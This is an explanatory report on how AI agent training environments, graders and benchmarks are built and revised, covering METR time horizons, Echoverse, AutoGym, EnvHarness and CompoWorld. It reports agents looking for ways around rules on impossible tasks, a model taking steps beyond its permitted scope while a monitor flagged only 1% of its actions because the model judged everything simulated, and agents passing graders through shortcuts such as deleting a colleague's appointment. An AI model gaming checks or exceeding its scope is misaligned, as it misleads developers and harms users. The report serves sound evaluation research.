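Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that every task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around the rules. In training, a developer can deliberately include some impossible tasks and reward the agent for stopping. Anthropic removed several early environments of this kind from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

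Instructions alone aren't enough for long tasks. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Testers also need to isolate the environment, check the isolation before each evaluation, and monitor the agent while it works.

The monitor has to judge for itself whether the systems are real. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

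## How environments are revised as models improve

An environment that suits one generation of agents may not suit the next. When agents can solve nearly all of its tasks, they learn little from it, and their scores no longer distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. Stronger agents also take on longer tasks, which can require parts of the application that the environment doesn't include, and they are better at finding faults in graders. Developers therefore keep revising their environments, and models now do much of that work.

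### How stronger agents wear out an environment

In group-based reinforcement learning, an agent stops learning from a task when all its attempts succeed, because every attempt then gets zero advantage. Solved tasks also become less reliable for ranking agents, because the gaps between scores are small relative to sampling error. Suppose one agent fails 4% of its tasks and another fails 2%. Users would notice that the better agent makes half as many mistakes. But on a test of 300 tasks, the expected gap is two percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the worse agent would tie or win roughly one time in ten.

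Longer tasks are more likely to run into gaps in an environment, even if the application it imitates never changes. If 2% of an agent's steps involve a feature the builder left out, a task of seven steps has a 13% chance of hitting at least one gap, while a task of 100 steps has an 87% chance.

Graders become less reliable as agents improve, because stronger agents can use more shortcuts. Xiaomi's agent found the fix for a bug by installing a newer release of the program, which required knowledge that the newer release would contain the fix. A weaker agent might never have tried this, and the developer would have thought the grader was sound.

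OSWorld, a desktop benchmark released in 2024, shows how fast scores can rise. At its release, the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version, so some of the rise may come from the repairs. As scores rise, grader errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Dong and colleagues judged 17.5% of the OSWorld failures they audited to be grading errors. At that rate, grading errors would account for about four of the 25 points GPT-5.4 missed.

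Models are much further from saturating tests of office work that spans several services. On one such test, AutomationBench, *CompoWorld* reports scores of 27.67% for the same GPT-5.4, 25.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36.33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score of a model with 35 billion parameters rose from 10.33% to 32.33% after training in CompoWorld's linked services. Newer models than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are now available, so today's best score is probably higher.

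### Measuring models that finish almost everything

The evaluation nonprofit METR has documented this problem in the most detail, mainly on software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

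According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

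Choices in the analysis also matter more as models improve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but changed its estimates for earlier models less.

Adding harder tasks helps, but it changes what the test measures. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for agents' time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied yearly growth from tenfold to 17-fold. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new set an improvement that outweighs this drawback.

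In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, where success is harder to define. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

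Long tasks also need a human comparison, which is expensive when a task takes days. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human time for long tasks. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

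Office environments will have the same problem. A builder can easily find ten people to reschedule a meeting and can check the result in a database. It is harder to find ten people to do a two-week project that ends in a recommendation, and harder to check what they recommend.

### Echoverse's revision loop

A low score doesn't always mean that the agent needs more training. In Echoverse, whose original construction pipeline already tested and repaired each application, the repairs continue after training starts. Pandya and colleagues treat each failed rollout as a test of four things at once:

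| Where the fault lies | Invented calendar example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent overlooks a clash on Thursday | Keep the task for training |
| Environment | The save button discards the new time | Repair the application |
| Task | The request names a colleague who isn't in the contacts | Repair the wording or the data |
| Grader | The expected answer comes from an old copy of the database | Repair the grader |

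The agents that checked the application during construction also sort these failures. They look at whether the interface allows the goal, whether the records named in the request exist, and whether the grader checked the right thing. They mainly have to decide whether the model or the environment caused the failure. When the cause is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer to hold the task back for repair, because that does less harm than training on a task that teaches the wrong behavior.

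Suppose a simulated booking site clears the dates whenever an agent changes the number of guests. The agent can then succeed only if it leaves the number alone and the default happens to be right. Reinforcement learning would wrongly teach it not to change the number, and on a real site it might book a room for one person when asked to book for a family of four.

Broken controls cause a different problem in imitation learning. It uses only successful rollouts, so the training data has no examples of anyone using a broken control.

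A repair may not reduce what a task requires, and the same rule applies during construction. Without this rule, the easiest way to raise the pass rate would be to delete the hard parts of each request.

Pandya and colleagues give figures for three of the repairs:

| World | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodging site | Guest-count control that agents couldn't work | 48% of affected bookings completable | 78% |
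| Forum | Interface faults and slow pages | 0 of 37 failing tasks solved | 36 of 37 |
| Chat | Grader out of step with the data | 34% of tasks gradable | 99% |

A few repairs produced large gains because one fault often blocks many tasks. The chat figures are perhaps the most worrying, since any score from before the repair could rest on only about a third of the tasks. The forum figures cover only 37 tasks that had failed, so they don't describe the whole forum. On the lodging site, the repair recovered 15 of 24 blocked bookings, and the other nine still needed something else.

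Other faults were simpler. The code-hosting world, for example, had the server logic for a feature but no control on the page for using it. A checker that read only the server's code could easily have missed the problem.

### Comparing two versions of a world

After two rounds of revision on the lodging site, the model trained there scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 50.4%. But Pandya and colleagues tested each model on tasks from its own version of the site, which leaves two of the four possible results missing:

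| | Tasks from version 1 | Tasks from version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on version 1 | 16.2% | Not reported |
| Model trained on version 2 | Not reported | 38.5% |

Echoverse's tasks and expected answers depend on the current application, so adding a control creates new tasks, and a new database changes the expected answers. Pandya and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore isolate the effect of one repair, and that the figures describe a whole round of revision.

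This is fair, but it means the rise from 16.2% to 38.5% combines the effects of better training and a better test. Suppose a model can do 38.5% of sound tasks. If only 42% of the tasks in version 1 were sound, the same model would score about 16.2% there. How much each contributed is unknown, and the model may well have learned a lot from the repaired site.

A developer could settle much of this by testing the model trained on version 1 on the tasks from version 2, which is one of the missing results. The test would not isolate the effect of any single repair, but a score of 20% would mean that most of the gain came from training on the better site, and a score of 35% would mean that most of it came from the changed test. Developers who revise an environment should keep the old model so they can make this comparison, and keep some tasks that work in both versions.

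### AutoGym: planning the answer before the environment

Revising environments by hand is slow, so several groups have models produce new ones to suit the agent. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which a model first writes a blueprint setting out a valid way to reach the answer, the data this requires and the conditions for success. The system then creates the database, the final answer and the grader.

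In the running example, a purchasing manager asks whether his suppliers in Asia are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that this means on-time deliveries, find the 96 relevant records among 800, and look up the required rate. The database contains traps, such as a similar threshold for a different measure and a results page that shows only 50 records. The system then runs the planned solution on the finished database and gets an on-time rate of 81.25%. The required rate is 90%, so the answer is no.

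AutoGym adjusts difficulty with separate controls for the number of reasoning steps, the vagueness of the request and the number of traps. After each round, it relaxes skills where the agent succeeds less than 30% of the time and makes skills above 80% harder. Noronha and colleagues compared the results with other office tasks that used the same seven tools, running Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each task:

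| Set of tasks | Hard (below 30%) | Medium | Easy (80% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| AutoGym, low settings | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |

Turning the controls up barely reduced the share of easy tasks. It mostly replaced medium tasks with hard ones, which is useful for ranking strong models but less useful for training, because models learn most from medium tasks. The low settings look considerably better for training Opus 4.6.

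Checking the tasks also changed their measured difficulty a great deal. Before repairs, 57% of the 350 tasks at the higher settings (about 200) looked hard. Afterwards, 280 tasks remained and 39% (about 109) were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143, even though the set had shrunk. At least 38 tasks had therefore looked difficult only because something was broken, so a developer who selects tasks by failure rate alone will include many broken ones.

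Generating 50 tasks costs $100 to $200, or $2 to $4 each, while Barber and Denain found that buyers pay $200 to $2,000 for most tasks. But people inspected every task that Noronha and colleagues kept, which presumably costs extra. Evidence about training is limited, since the only experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters.

### EnvHarness: changing an environment from outside

Google's approach keeps the old environment and puts a layer of software around it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, use three kinds of change:

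| Component | What it changes | Invented calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The starting state | Fill Thursday afternoon before the agent begins |
| Contract | The available actions, their effects or what the agent sees | Show only the first ten events in a listing |
| Chain | The length of the task | Add a second job in another application |

A Stage works by running ordinary actions before the agent starts. If the original state is s₀, the application's transition rule is T and the actions are a₁ to aₖ, the new starting state is

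s₀′ = T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₖ).

The agent therefore always starts from a state the application can actually reach, which isn't guaranteed when a model edits the database directly.

A second program, EnvRigger, chooses the changes. It analyzes the agent's attempt at a task to identify a weakness, writes a change that targets it, and runs the agent again. For example, if an agent always succeeds by reading only the first screen of events, EnvRigger might put the clash on the second screen. If the new version is too easy or seems impossible, EnvRigger revises or rejects it.

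Huang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks covering household text games, websites, coding and office work. Agents that drew lessons from the altered environments did better on held-out tasks than agents that used the originals. The largest gain was 9.0 points, and the largest with reinforcement learning was 6.5 points. On a coding benchmark, agents also kept improving as the number of altered environments grew, while gains from ordinary and generated environments levelled off.

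The original grader still scores the original task, so nobody has to trust a new grader written by a model. But the original grader may not check for failures that the change makes possible. Suppose a Stage adds a colleague's appointment at three on Thursday, when the agent must schedule a client meeting. If the grader checks only the client meeting, an agent that deletes the colleague's appointment to make room will pass. The layer also can't add features that an application lacks, so it would have done little to improve Echoverse's code-hosting world.

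### Longer tasks and rewards that adapt

*CompoWorld* makes tasks longer by linking existing services. A program picks a route through several services, and each step needs information from the one before. The route must return to at least one service because something has changed since the agent's last visit. For example, an agent might read a calendar, get a new date from a client's message, and have to check the calendar again. Builders can lengthen the route without writing another application, as long as each service supports what the longer task requires.

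*CompoWorld* also adjusts the reward as the agent improves. If a share p of the current attempts meets a criterion, the criterion gets the weight

w = λ + (1 − p),

where λ is a small positive number. An attempt's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose seven of eight attempts move the meeting, seven correct the plan and only one emails the client. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.225, 0.225 and 0.975. An attempt that does everything except send the email earns 0.32, compared with 0.67 under equal weights.

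This directs training towards whatever the agent still leaves out. It also makes grading errors more harmful, because a criterion that nearly every attempt fails may be impossible to meet or wrongly written. If the one attempt that passed the email check did so by a trick, the formula would reward that trick heavily.

### When builder and learner share blind spots

Better coding models will probably build better environments. Many of the faults in Echoverse were ordinary software bugs, and a model that writes and tests code more reliably should leave fewer of them. A model can also try thousands of tasks through the interface, which is how Echoverse found a problem with a control that a person would have used without trouble.

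The risk is that the builder, the checker and the agent in training all make the same mistakes. Suppose a builder leaves 100 faults that it can't detect. An independent checker that catches 90% of faults would miss ten, but a checker based on the same model as the builder might miss 70 because it misunderstands the same things. If all the models assume that everyone in a meeting shares a time zone, the environment's calendar will lack time zones and no task will need them. The agent will then score well in the environment but fail when it has to schedule a meeting with a client in another time zone.

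*CompoWorld* acknowledges that tests written by the coding agent "may inherit blind spots from the implementation", so a separate session writes further tests from the specification alone. This stops these tests from copying the code's mistakes, but two sessions of one model can still misread a specification in the same way.

AutoGym shows how hard shared blind spots are to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on them than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For gpt-oss-120b, 70% of the tasks at the higher settings were hard. Noronha and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the tasks measure real ability. That is probably mostly right, since Opus is the stronger model, but tasks written by one Claude model might also suit another. Testing a strong model from a different company would help separate these two explanations.

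Models also seem better at building a test than at deciding what to test. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation for researchers is much more open-ended than filling in a calendar, so generated office tasks may still be useful. But the result is a reason for people to choose the workflows and for developers to take new cases from real failures rather than rely on a model to come up with them.

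### Which kinds of realism increase

Revision doesn't make an environment more realistic in every way. Builders tend to deepen the data and the workflows, and to give up realism where it would make results harder to reproduce:

| Aspect | Usual direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Links between records and users | More realistic | Longer tasks depend on them |
| Permissions, errors and controls | More realistic | Agents fail on broken ones |
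| Dates and background activity | Frozen | A task must mean the same thing every time |
| Appearance | Varied or simplified | One product's layout matters less than the skill |
| Difficulty of tasks | Often above real use | Easy tasks no longer teach |

In reinforcement learning, the fixed dates and data that Pandya and colleagues chose are clearly worth the lost realism, because an agent's attempts are comparable only if they start from the same state. But the agent gets no practice with a calendar that changes while it works, unless the developer scripts the changes.

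AutoGym had the same kind of trade-off. A language model rated its office tasks on seven qualities, and interface realism scored lowest, at 78 out of 100. Noronha and colleagues attribute this to the mock tools, which use simplified records and a separate database for each task. Environment realism scored 86, losing points mainly because some traps looked unnatural. Such traps can make a test harder, but they can also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

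Li and colleagues group the ways environments evolve into three categories: changing the internal settings of a simulated world, adjusting difficulty, and adding more or different environments. None of these necessarily makes an environment more like the product it represents. If a developer keeps replacing solved requests with harder ones, the test can become less like what users ask for, even as the underlying software improves.

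A saturated test of ordinary requests is therefore worth keeping alongside harder tests. If an agent has moved meetings correctly 99% of the time for a year and a new version does so only 94% of the time, the developer has found a serious problem that a test of only difficult projects could miss.
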